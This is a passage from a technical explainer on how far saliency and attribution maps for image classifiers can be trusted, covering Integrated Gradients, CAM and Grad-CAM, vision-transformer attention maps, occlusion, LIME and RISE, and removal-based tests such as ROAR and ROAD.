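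The proof assumes that some of the baseline lies outside the chosen range, since otherwise there would be nowhere to bend the score. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes the bent functions, which ReLU networks of reasonable size can represent. The theorem does not apply to linear models, because their scores cannot bend. Dividing a linear model's attribution for a pixel by the pixel's value minus its baseline value gives the exact slope, unless the two values are equal. Without this division, even a linear model's attribution can have the opposite sign to the slope. With the white baseline in the table, for example, pixel 1 has an attribution of −0.4 although brightening it raises d.

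The theorem is a worst-case result, and training may seldom produce a network that behaves like h near the image. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this concern with a much simpler family of models, atⁿ − t, where a is random and n is fixed. For suitable baselines, the attribution at t = 1 has the wrong sign for at least a quarter but fewer than half of these models.

They also tested conventionally trained networks on handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs, with accuracies of 99%, 90% and 80%. For each dataset, they trained ten convolutional networks and examined 20 test images, with a sample of ten pixels. They changed each pixel by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the network's output. They then checked whether the attributions could predict whether brightening a pixel raised the output more than darkening it did, and whether the output was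 unusually sensitive to that pixel. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing on both questions.

The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which are not complete, also failed in the image experiments. The results are consistent with the theorem, but completeness cannot be the only cause of the failure. On tabular data with few features, such as credit applications, those three methods sometimes did much better than chance. Bilodeau and colleagues conjecture that this is because the models for such data are simpler. A single pixel has little influence in most photographs, so the experiments don't establish how well the maps would do with larger regions.

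Unlike the complete methods, the plain gradient is guaranteed, wherever it exists, to correctly describe the effect of a sufficiently small change. In the example, it distinguishes +1 from −2. But a change of 10% of a pixel's range may already be too large for the guarantee to hold.

The paper's remedy is to test the network directly. A user can find out whether a watermark matters by changing its pixels at random many times and checking whether the output changes. If the output cannot change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs can detect a 1% response to changes of 5% in ten pixels, with a sensitivity above 90% and no false alarms. By the same calculation, one pixel needs only a handful of runs, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels. The user also has to choose the question first, because the runs for one question may not be useful for answering another.

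Several later methods replace the straight path with a different one, among them Spectral Integrated Gradients and the method in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025). This can improve a map's scores in faithfulness tests, but the theorem still applies. With a single pixel, the score changes by the same total along every path from 0 to 1, so f and h still get the same attribution. Agreement between methods isn't much reassurance either, since two methods may agree because they share axioms. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions.

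*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit on attributions when models are retrained. If features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models, and complete in the sense of ordering every pair. Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have the same brightness. One training run may produce a network that relies on the left pixel, and another may produce an equally accurate network that relies on the right one. A faithful ranking that orders the two pixels has to change between the networks, so a ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves them tied.

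## Class activation maps and attention maps

A class activation map assigns a number to each cell of a coarse grid over the image. The numbers come from the last layer of a convolutional network that still records where in the image each pattern occurred. People also use the attention weights of vision transformers to see which parts of an image the network used. Both kinds of map can highlight places that had no influence on the label, even though a coarse map might seem a safer guide than a pixel-level one because single pixels rarely matter much to a photograph's label.

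### The last feature maps

A convolutional network slides small filters over the image. Each filter responds to one pattern, and its responses at all positions form a feature map. Later layers apply new filters to the feature maps of earlier ones, and the maps shrink. Filters in the last layers tend to respond to parts of objects. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, there are usually hundreds of feature maps in the last layers, often measuring 14 by 14 or 7 by 7 cells.

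Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, worked with networks that end in two simple steps. Global average pooling replaces each feature map with its mean, and a linear layer turns the means into class scores. If the maps have H by W cells, the score of class c is

z_c = b_c + Σₖ wₖ × (1/HW) Σ Aₖ(u,v),

where Aₖ(u,v) is the value of feature map k in cell (u,v), wₖ is the weight of that feature map for class c, and b_c is a constant called the bias. The class activation map (CAM) uses the same weights but skips the averaging:

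M_c(u,v) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(u,v).

Suppose one feature map responds to wheels and another to fur, and their weights for "truck" are 2 and −1. A cell with a wheel response of 3 and a fur response of 1 has a truck score of 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5.

Most networks of the time ended in several dense layers, so Zhou and colleagues removed those and retrained, which usually lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points. In the localisation test where the gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues failed on 46.4% of images, the best CAM failed on 42.9%. A more elaborate rule for drawing the boxes reduced that to 37.1%. The maps also differ between classes. In a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covered the round top and the map for "palace" covered the flat part below.

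### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need to retrain. Their method works on a network with any kind of layers after the last feature maps, because it takes the weights from gradients. It first computes the slope of the class score with respect to every cell of every feature map, and averages the slopes within each map:

αₖ = (1/HW) Σ ∂z_c/∂Aₖ(u,v).

It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and replaces negative results with zero:

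L_c(u,v) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(u,v)).

Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative cells because these probably belong to other classes in the image. When the negative cells were kept, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the desired class and located objects less well. With one guess per image, Grad-CAM failed to locate 56.5% of objects on an unmodified network, and CAM failed to locate 57.2% on the retrained version. With five guesses, CAM was slightly better.

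The same researchers also multiply the map by the output of guided backpropagation to recover fine detail, such as the stripes of a tiger cat. All of that detail comes from guided backpropagation, which partly reconstructs the image regardless of the network's decision.

### A small grid stretched over a photograph

A 7 by 7 map laid over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has one number for each 32 by 32 block of pixels. Programs fill the gaps by bilinear interpolation, which blends the values of the nearest cells. If two neighbouring cells hold 1 and 0, the displayed value falls evenly over the 32 pixels between their centres, although the network never computed the values in between. The soft outline of a typical heatmap comes from this blending, so it can't show whether the evidence stopped at the edge of the object or 20 pixels beyond it.

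Programs also usually rescale each map so that its largest value gets the brightest colour. A map that peaks at 0.04 then looks as strong as one that peaks at 4.

Zhou and colleagues attribute some of the localisation errors to the coarse grid. A standard GoogLeNet, with a 7 by 7 grid, failed to localise the object in 49.3% of images when allowed five guesses. Their modified version, with a 14 by 14 grid, failed in 43.0%, although it classified images less accurately. Part of the gain may come from the other changes they made to the network.

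A poor localisation score alone isn't enough to identify its cause. The brain-scan classifier of Akter and colleagues correctly labelled about 95% of pituitary tumours, but the brightest pixel of its Grad-CAM map fell inside the tumour in only 7% of those scans. The map's grid may have been too coarse, or the network may have used cues outside the tumour.

### Why the map is not a second opinion

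In a network that ends in global average pooling and a linear layer, the map and the score are tied together exactly. Averaging the CAM over all its cells gives

(1/HW) Σ M_c(u,v) = (1/HW) Σ Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(u,v) = Σₖ wₖ × (mean of Aₖ) = z_c − b_c.

The second step only changes the order of the additions. The mean of the map is the class score minus its bias.

If the bias is 0, a 2 by 2 class activation map with the values (4, 0, 0, 0) gives a score of 1, because its mean is 1. The maps (0, 0, 0, 4) and (1, 1, 1, 1) give the same score. The score equals the map's mean plus the bias, so completeness holds here too, with the cells of the feature maps in place of pixels and all-zero feature maps as the baseline.

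Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) conclude in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* that the map is a spatial rearrangement of the score, not an independent measurement of the decision. If a network wrongly gives an X-ray a high score for pneumonia, the map's mean must also be high, so a bright patch is certain to appear somewhere. A doctor who takes that patch as confirmation of the score is counting the same evidence twice.

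The map still shows the patch's position, which the score does not. The maps (4, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 4) have the same score, but the difference between them matters if the bottom-right cell covers a copyright tag. Chapagai and colleagues make this point, though in their hospital study, covered in a later section, position revealed little about which predictions were wrong.

In these networks, the gradient of the class score with respect to feature map k is wₖ/HW in every cell, so Grad-CAM returns the CAM divided by HW, with negative cells set to zero. If any cell is negative, the result omits evidence against the class and no longer adds up to the score. For example, leaving out the division by HW, Grad-CAM changes the map (6, −2, 0, 0), which has a mean of 1, to (6, 0, 0, 0), which has a mean of 1.5.

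CAMs also share a weakness with gradient maps of a single score. Raising one feature map's weight by the same amount for every class changes every CAM but doesn't change any predicted label. As with gradient maps, subtracting one class's map from another's cancels the change.

### Highlighting regions that the network does not use

Grad-CAM gives each feature map one weight for the whole image. This is harmless after global average pooling, which treats all cells alike, but a dense layer can weight each cell differently. For example, suppose a single 2 by 2 feature map holds the values (2, 0, 0, 4) and the score equals the top-left value. The gradients are (1, 0, 0, 0) and their average is 0.25, so Grad-CAM returns (0.5, 0, 0, 1). The brightest cell is the bottom-right one, which has no effect on the score.

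Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) show in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* that this happens in realistic networks. They trained a version of VGG16, a convolutional network, on photographs in 1,000 classes. Its last feature maps have 14 rows, and they permanently set to zero all the weights connecting the bottom nine rows to the first dense layer. Because the filters overlap, the five remaining rows still receive some information from lower pixels, and only the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, have no effect on the scores. The network classified 66.5% of test photographs correctly, compared with 71.5% without the restriction.

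Their theorem concerns a simpler network with one convolutional layer, a pooling step and one linear layer. The weights for the lower half of the grid are zero, and all the others are random, with mean 0 and variance τ². With V filters, the expected Grad-CAM value of any cell is at least

(V − 20)/√V × √(h′w′/16π) × τ²/(hw) × ‖m‖,

where the feature maps measure h by w cells before pooling and h′ by w′ after it, and ‖m‖ is the length of the list of brightness values in the patch under the cell. With more than 20 filters, this is positive for every patch that isn't completely black, including patches in the unused half. The reason is fairly simple. With random weights, the sum in Grad-CAM is as likely to be negative as positive, and the method discards the negative results, so the average of what remains is above zero. The theorem therefore applies only before training.

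To test the trained network, Taimeskhanov and colleagues made two sets of 100 images with one animal in the upper part and another of the same kind in the unused strip. They made one set by joining pairs of photographs and the other with an image generator. To score each map, they took the square root of the sum of the squared values in the strip, divided it by the same quantity for the whole map, and multiplied by 100. A map equally bright everywhere would score 49.

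| Method | Weight of a feature map | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | average slope | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | average of the positive slopes, adjusted by higher derivatives | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGrad-CAM | average slope, with active cells counting more | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Score-CAM | score of the image after masking it with the feature map | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | fall in the score when the feature map is set to zero | 21.0 | 20.8 |
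| Opti-CAM | chosen to maximise the score of the masked image | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| HiResCAM | a separate slope for each cell | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Most methods put less heat in the strip than an even spread would, but every method that uses a single weight per feature map put some there. Eigen-CAM, another variant, scored above 50 on both sets. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM put heat in the strip without using gradients, so the single weight is a more likely cause than the gradients. Grad-CAM has this fault but passes the randomisation tests described later, so passing them does not rule the fault out.

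HiResCAM avoids it by multiplying each cell by its own slope, which gives (2, 0, 0, 0) in the small example. But its maps were blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although only 24% of the image was unused. The five active rows of the grid line up with the top 80 rows of pixels but depend on pixels as far down as row 170, and HiResCAM draws all of that evidence near the top. For every method in the table, a cell's position in the grid is therefore only a rough guide to which pixels affect its value.

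The experiment is deliberately extreme, since ordinary training rarely sets a whole block of weights to exactly zero. It proves that the fault can occur, but does not measure how large the fault is in an ordinary network with dense layers.

### Attention weights in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a token, a list of several hundred numbers. It adds a class token that belongs to no patch, and computes the class scores from the final state of that token. In each layer, the tokens exchange information through attention. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, set out the steps. The network computes three lists from every token: a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that token i gives to token j is

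aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (qᵢ·kⱼ/√d),

where d is the length of the lists. Token i then receives the weighted sum Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ. A layer usually does this several times in parallel, with different weights, in what are called heads. Afterwards it processes each token separately.

The usual attention map shows the weights that the class token gives to the patches in the last layer, averaged over the heads, but leaves out the patches' values. Suppose three patches get the weights 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and their values raise the score for "cat" by 0, 5 and 0 per unit of weight. The second patch then contributes 0.5 and the others nothing, but the map highlights the first. The weights also aren't specific to a class, so a photograph of a cat and a dog has the same attention map for both animals.

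By the last layer, the token at a patch's position also holds information from other patches. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed, corrects for this mixing by following the attention weights back through the layers. If the class token's weight on token 1 is 0.8, and token 1's weight on patch 2 one layer earlier is 0.9, this route adds 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 to patch 2's score. A patch's score is the sum over all such routes. Rollout still ignores the value vectors and the processing between attention steps.

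Relevance propagation instead starts from the score of one class, so its map is specific to that class. It divides the score among the inputs of the last layer, divides each share among the inputs of the layer before, and continues back to the patches. The map depends on the rules for dividing the shares, which researchers have extended to attention heads.

Jeanneret and colleagues remove the need for such rules by changing the network. In their design, patches don't exchange information with each other, and the class token only adds up what it receives from them. The score is then an exact sum of patch contributions, but the network loses some accuracy. The attention weights still depend on all the patches, so removing one patch would change the contributions of the rest.

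### Background patches that store information

Attention maps of many vision transformers have small, intense spots in empty areas such as sky or a plain wall. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues examined these spots in DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled images, in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023). About 2% of its patch tokens, the vectors that represent patches of the image, had a norm (magnitude) roughly ten times that of the others. These outliers appeared around the middle layers, mostly at patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

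The researchers then tested what the outlier tokens contained. A linear model could identify a normal patch's position in the image from its token 41.7% of the time, but an outlier's only 22.8% of the time. It also reconstructed the pixels of outlier patches less accurately. But the outlier tokens held more information about the whole image. A linear classifier given a single token identified the type of aircraft in a photograph 17.1% of the time when the token was normal and 79.1% of the time when it was an outlier. The gap was much smaller on the 1,000-class photographs, where accuracy was 65.8% with a normal token and 69.0% with an outlier.

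Darcet and colleagues conclude that the network reuses patches with little content to store information about the whole image. A bright spot in the sky beside an aircraft may therefore mark where the network stores information about the aircraft. Someone reading the attention map would naturally but wrongly conclude that the network recognised aircraft by the sky.

Their remedy is to add a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch and that the network discards at the end. Networks trained with registers had no outliers, and their accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. *ViT-5* (2026), an updated design for vision transformers, includes four registers by default.

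Darcet and colleagues inferred the storage role from what the tokens contained. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, intervened in trained networks. In one network, fewer than ten neurons in a middle layer consistently had very high activations at the outliers. The researchers copied each of these neurons' highest activation to a patch of their choice and set the neuron's activation to zero everywhere else. The outlier moved to the chosen patch and the class token's attention shifted there too, which let the researchers arrange the bright spots in the shape of a heart.

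They also moved the outliers into an added blank token outside the image. The spots vanished from the attention maps, and accuracy on the 1,000 classes stayed at 71.3%. When they instead switched the neurons off, accuracy fell by about 20%. The network therefore depends on these activations, but they don't have to be at that patch of sky. This is the best evidence that we can infer little from the position of such a spot about which part of the image supported the label.

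However, a high norm does not reliably identify the misleading spots. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the original experiments on more networks. In one version of DINOv2, a spot dominated the attention map even though its token had an ordinary norm. They also found outliers in small networks, whereas Darcet and colleagues had linked them to large ones.

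Registers may not solve the whole problem either. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) measured how similar each patch token is to the class token, which is a different quantity from attention. The most similar patch lay inside the object's bounding box in 42.7% of images for a standard vision transformer and 68.4% for a convolutional network. With registers added, the transformer's figure was 41.5%.

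Shi and colleagues then masked patches in the input image. Hiding the half of the patches most similar to the class token did not reduce accuracy, and raised it slightly in one network. Hiding the least similar half reduced accuracy sharply. Shi and colleagues infer that information about the object spreads into the background tokens during processing, and they call these background patches shortcuts. These patches differ from the copyright tag, though, because hiding their pixels did not reduce accuracy, at least while the object was still visible.

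## Removing parts of the image to make a map or to test one

Most of the maps described so far depend on quantities inside the network, such as slopes or activations. A researcher can also hide part of an image, run the classifier again and record how the score changes. This requires only the classifier's output, and it is the most direct way to find out which region would change the decision. Researchers also use it to test maps made by other methods. But hiding a region means replacing it with something else, and the classifier responds to the replacement too.

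### Covering one patch at a time

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether a network identifies the object in a photograph or relies on the surroundings. They moved a grey square across the photograph and recorded the network's output at each position. In this method, called occlusion, the attribution at each position is the original score minus the score with the square there. If covering a cat's face lowers the score for "tiger cat" from 9 to 5, the attribution there is 4. A negative attribution means that the score rose, and Selvaraju and colleagues suggest that the covered region may then contain evidence for a competing class.

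Occlusion takes many runs of the network. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, used a 64 by 64 pixel square and moved it 8 pixels at a time. On a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, the square has 21 positions in each direction, for a total of 441 runs.

The size of the square also changes the map. Selvaraju and colleagues tried widths from 10 to 90 pixels and chose 35 based on appearance, as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness. A small square may leave enough of the face visible for the network to recognise it, so the score hardly changes. A large one covers the face and the collar together, so the map can't show their separate effects.

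### Hiding random combinations

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which hides several regions of an image at once. LIME's default settings for images are 50 regions and 1,000 samples, according to *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019).

1. Divide the image into superpixels.
2. Turn a random selection of them grey and record the classifier's score. Repeat this for every sample.
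3. Give more weight to the samples that are closest to the original image.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from the list of visible superpixels:

score ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w₅₀z₅₀,

where zₖ is 1 if superpixel k is visible and 0 if it is grey. The map colours each superpixel by its weight wₖ.

LIME's first step, dividing the image into superpixels, limits what the map can show. If one superpixel contains both a copyright tag and a piece of fence, both get the same number. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) calls the segmentation crucial for this reason and compares alternatives to the default algorithm, Quick-Shift. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) does the same for images of documents.

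RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, needs no superpixels. It draws a grid of 7 by 7 cells and keeps each cell with a probability of one half. It then enlarges the grid with soft edges, shifts it by a random distance, and darkens the photograph wherever the grid has no cell. After thousands of such masks, the attribution of pixel λ is

S(λ) = (1/(N·E[M])) Σ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) Mᵢ(λ),

where f is the score, I ⊙ Mᵢ is the image under mask i, N is the number of masks and E[M] is the average share of the image that a mask keeps. In words, S(λ) estimates the average score over the masked images in which pixel λ is visible. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another. They avoided hiding single pixels independently because slight changes to scattered pixels can shift a network's output considerably.

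In one example from Petsiuk and colleagues, a network also detected a cow in a photograph of several sheep. The RISE map for "cow" covered the only black sheep. They suggest that the training data may have contained few black sheep.

### Two cues for the same label

Hiding one region at a time fails when two regions carry the same evidence. An example is the score max(a, b) from the discussion of Shapley values, where a and b are each 1 when their region is visible and 0 when it is hidden. A third region, c, does not affect the score. The table gives each method's attributions for the three regions.

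| Method | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, one region at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LIME, all samples weighted equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| LIME, each hidden region cutting a sample's weight to a quarter | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| RISE | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

Suppose a classifier gives an image a score of 1 if either region a or region b is visible, and ignores a third region. Covering a or b alone leaves the score at 1, so occlusion gives both the same attribution as the ignored region. Covering both with one larger square would reveal that they matter, but this works only if they are close together.

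LIME finds a and b because some of its samples hide both. Those samples become rarer, and the weights of a and b shrink, as LIME more strongly favours samples close to the original. RISE also ranks a and b first, but it gives the irrelevant region, c, a score of 0.75 because most masked images that show c also show a or b. Only the differences within a RISE map are informative, so a moderately bright patch may have had no effect.

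Photographs contain a lot of redundant information. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in every image of a 1,000-class dataset with the average colour, then trained a new network on the altered images. It classified 63.5% of the altered test images correctly, compared with 76.7% for one trained and tested on intact images.

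### Grading a map by removal

If a map ranks the pixels correctly, removing the top-ranked ones should lower the classifier's score quickly. Petsiuk and colleagues based two tests on this idea. The deletion test replaces pixels with a constant colour, a few at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. It plots the probability of the predicted class against the fraction of pixels removed and measures the area under the curve, so a smaller area is better. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

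The two tests score maps on different properties, as the three-region example shows. Each region makes up a third of the image, and the probability is max(a, b). Suppose one map ranks the regions a, b, c and another ranks them a, c, b.

| Ranking | Probability during deletion | Area | Probability during insertion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.83 |
| a, c, b | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.83 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.83 |

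The second map gets a worse deletion score because it ranks an irrelevant region above b. Both maps get the same insertion score because region a alone is enough to restore the label. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion also favours maps that mark a few places sharply, while insertion favours more spread-out maps.

Petsiuk and colleagues chose different fills for the insertion and deletion tests. For insertion they used a blurred canvas, because a network may label an oval region on a plain canvas "balloon". The blurred canvas also gave every method a higher score. For deletion they used a constant colour, because blurring small regions had little effect: a good network can guess the missing detail from the surroundings. They stated that their aim in deletion was to fool the classifier as quickly as possible. These were their results for one network, a ResNet-50, on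 photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.142 | 0.662 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |

RISE also came first on a second network. The deletion test may favor RISE because the test blacks out regions of the image and RISE builds its maps by darkening regions. That can't be the whole explanation, because occlusion also hides regions and came last.

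### When the patch itself lowers the score

When part of a photograph is replaced with grey, the classifier's score may fall simply because the training data contained no images with grey holes. Hooker and colleagues measured how large this effect can be by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph. The original network's accuracy on these images was 0.5%, but a network retrained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%. This suggests that the remaining pixels still held most of the information, and that most of the original network's drop in accuracy occurred because it had not been trained on such images.

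Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which uses retraining to remove the effect. It ranks the pixels of every training and test image with the method being tested, replaces the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% with the average colour, and trains new networks from scratch on the altered images. Lower accuracy indicates a better ranking. They applied ROAR to 18 variants of attribution methods on three collections of photographs and trained five networks for each setting. As controls, they used a random ranking and an edge detector that does not use the network.

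Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than the random ranking at every level of removal. SmoothGrad was no better than random, although it takes 15 times as much computation. Two variants of SmoothGrad, one that squares the noisy maps before averaging them and one that takes their variance, did far better than random. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects, but they had no explanation for the large gain.

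### A different model

One objection to ROAR is that it tests new networks rather than the one the map describes. *GANMEX* (2020) argues that the result reflects the key features of the dataset more than any particular model. Suppose a network recognises horses only by the copyright tag, and a map correctly marks the tag. When ROAR removes the tag from every picture, the new networks learn to recognise the horse, so accuracy stays high and the map scores badly even though it is faithful.

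Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model differs from the original, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the pixels were uninformative or other pixels duplicated their information. This argument supports ROAR's good scores better than its bad ones. The poor score for gradients means that new networks could classify the images without the marked pixels, but it doesn't show whether the original network used them.

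Their own demonstration on artificial data illustrates the problem. Each example has 16 features:

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10.

The class depends on the sign of z, which affects only four of the 16 features. A much stronger disturbance, η, affects all 16, and ε adds a little random noise. Hooker and colleagues ranked the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that z doesn't affect. When they removed features in this order without retraining, accuracy soon fell, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until those 12 features were gone. They took this as evidence that removing features with retraining evaluates a ranking correctly.

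But the 12 features are suppressors, like the blank wall under the flickering lamp. The original model uses them to subtract η from the other four, so removing them damages its predictions by leaving η in. Retraining shows only which features contain information about the class.

### Holes that reveal the label

Retraining introduces another problem, because the new networks can learn from the shape of the holes. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a hole on the same side, and a retrained network can tell from the hole which side the object was on. Accuracy then stays high, so the good map fails the test.

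To measure this leak, they trained a network to sort small photographs into ten classes from the masks alone, without any pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images. The leak may be one reason some maps did worse than random in ROAR, since random holes contain no information about the class.

Their fix, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), makes the holes harder to see. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted mean of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four that share a side and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. If the side neighbours have brightness 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the missing pixel is set to 4 × 0.6/6 + 4 × 0.3/12 = 0.5. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, the program solves for all their values together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't learn to detect the averaging.

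Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by removing the most relevant pixels first and once by removing the least relevant first. With a constant fill and retraining, the rank correlation between the two results was −0.01, so a method's place in one ranking did not predict its place in the other. The interpolated fill raised the correlation to 0.61. It also made retraining nearly unnecessary, because the rankings with and without retraining had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders. Skipping retraining cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds. It also means that ROAD tests the original network, which avoids the objection that a retrained network is a different model.

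### A preference for blocks

Tests can give consistent results and still share a bias. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) compared two ways of randomly removing half of each picture, using photographs of 200 bird species. Retrained networks reached 71.0% accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered, but only 28.2% when they formed a single random rectangle. The rectangle would therefore score as a much better explanation under ROAR, although neither pattern contains any information about the network. The likely reason for the gap is that a lone missing pixel resembles its neighbours, while a rectangle can hide the entire bird.

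Real maps gain from the same effect. Song and colleagues blurred the maps of several methods before running the tests, which improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. ROAD's interpolated fill therefore does not remove the bias. Earlier, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reported that smoothing its own map raised the map's ROAR result to about the level of the best methods.

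Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network. Song and colleagues conclude that a better ROAR score does not by itself prove that a map is more informative. Blurring might still make a map more accurate by averaging out noise, so the random rectangle is stronger evidence of the bias. The bias could also explain part of the success of the two SmoothGrad relatives that removed whole objects.

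### Avoiding visible holes altogether

Some researchers replace the removed region with realistic content. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* changes one step of LIME, using an image generator to fill the hidden superpixels instead of turning them grey. The map then also depends on what the generator puts there.

*ConEx* (2026) uses the FunnyBirds benchmark alongside deletion and insertion. The birds in FunnyBirds are computer-generated, so a program can redraw one without its beak or tail and without leaving a hole in the image, which isn't possible with photographs of real birds. The change in the classifier's score gives a reference value for the importance of the missing part.

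Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, test maps without removing any of the image. They join four photographs into a mosaic, two from one class and two from others, and measure how much of the map's positive attribution falls on the two photographs from the first class. The test works only if the evidence for a class lies in the photographs of that class, and it doesn't measure whether the map marks the relevant part within a photograph.

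### Which fill, and which class

A study of breast scans shows how much the result of a deletion test can depend on the fill. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) trained a vision transformer to sort MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They ran the deletion test with four replacements: a black value and a white value far outside the range of the scans, the darkest value in each scan, and an attention mask. The mask stops the transformer from using a patch, so no fill is needed. The table shows some of the areas under the deletion curve, where lower is better. Gradient attention rollout is attention rollout weighted by the slopes of a class score.

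| Ranking | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With the black fill, no method is clearly better than a random ranking, and HiResCAM is slightly worse. With the attention mask, all three maps are far better than random. The black fill is too crude a test to distinguish the maps from a random ranking, so using it alone could have made them look worthless.

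The choice of class also mattered. Plain attention maps are not specific to a class, so to compare them fairly with class-specific methods, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each class-specific method's maps over the three classes. Grad-CAM's area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which is worse than the two attention maps' 0.407 and 0.413. They infer that part of the advantage of class-specific methods comes from knowing the class. The averaged maps also used absolute slopes, so the class was not the only thing that changed. The classifier was right only 57% of the time, and these rankings may not carry over to a better one. Poolpol and colleagues also list the size of the removed pieces among the sensitive choices, but their reported results don't vary it.

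### Localisation and faithfulness, measured separately

If a network relies on the background, a faithful map of it will localise objects badly, which is partly why Petsiuk and colleagues designed their tests. Akter and colleagues measured both faithfulness and localisation in the brain-scan study mentioned earlier. They trained a network once in the ordinary way and once with an extra training term that rewards Grad-CAM maps that flip or shift along with the image. The pointing game in the table counts how often the map's brightest pixel lies inside the tumour. Region removal is a variant of the deletion test that removes superpixels.

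| Measure | Better if | Ordinary training | With the additional term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | higher | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Share of the heat inside the tumour | higher | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion | higher | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion | lower | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region removal | higher | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both localisation measures improved, but among the faithfulness tests, insertion improved, deletion worsened and region removal stayed the same. The changes in insertion and deletion may be due to chance, since they are smaller than the spread of about 0.07 between the study's five splits of the patients. Even if they are real, the better localisation gives no reason to believe that the maps became more faithful.

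With ordinary training, the brightest pixel in the maps for pituitary tumours rarely fell inside the tumour, yet these maps had by far the best deletion score of any tumour type, 0.07, compared with 0.69 for meningiomas. The maps may correctly mark evidence outside the tumour, or the network may rarely predict "pituitary" for any damaged scan, in which case every ranking of the pixels would get a low deletion score. The low insertion score for pituitary tumours, 0.43, fits the second explanation. Testing a random ranking of the pixels in the same scans would help to separate the two.

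### Why this class and not that one

The tests described so far track the probability of one class. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, object that users often want a comparison, such as why the classifier labels a photograph a husky rather than a Shih-tzu, or a broader explanation, such as why it labels the photograph a dog.

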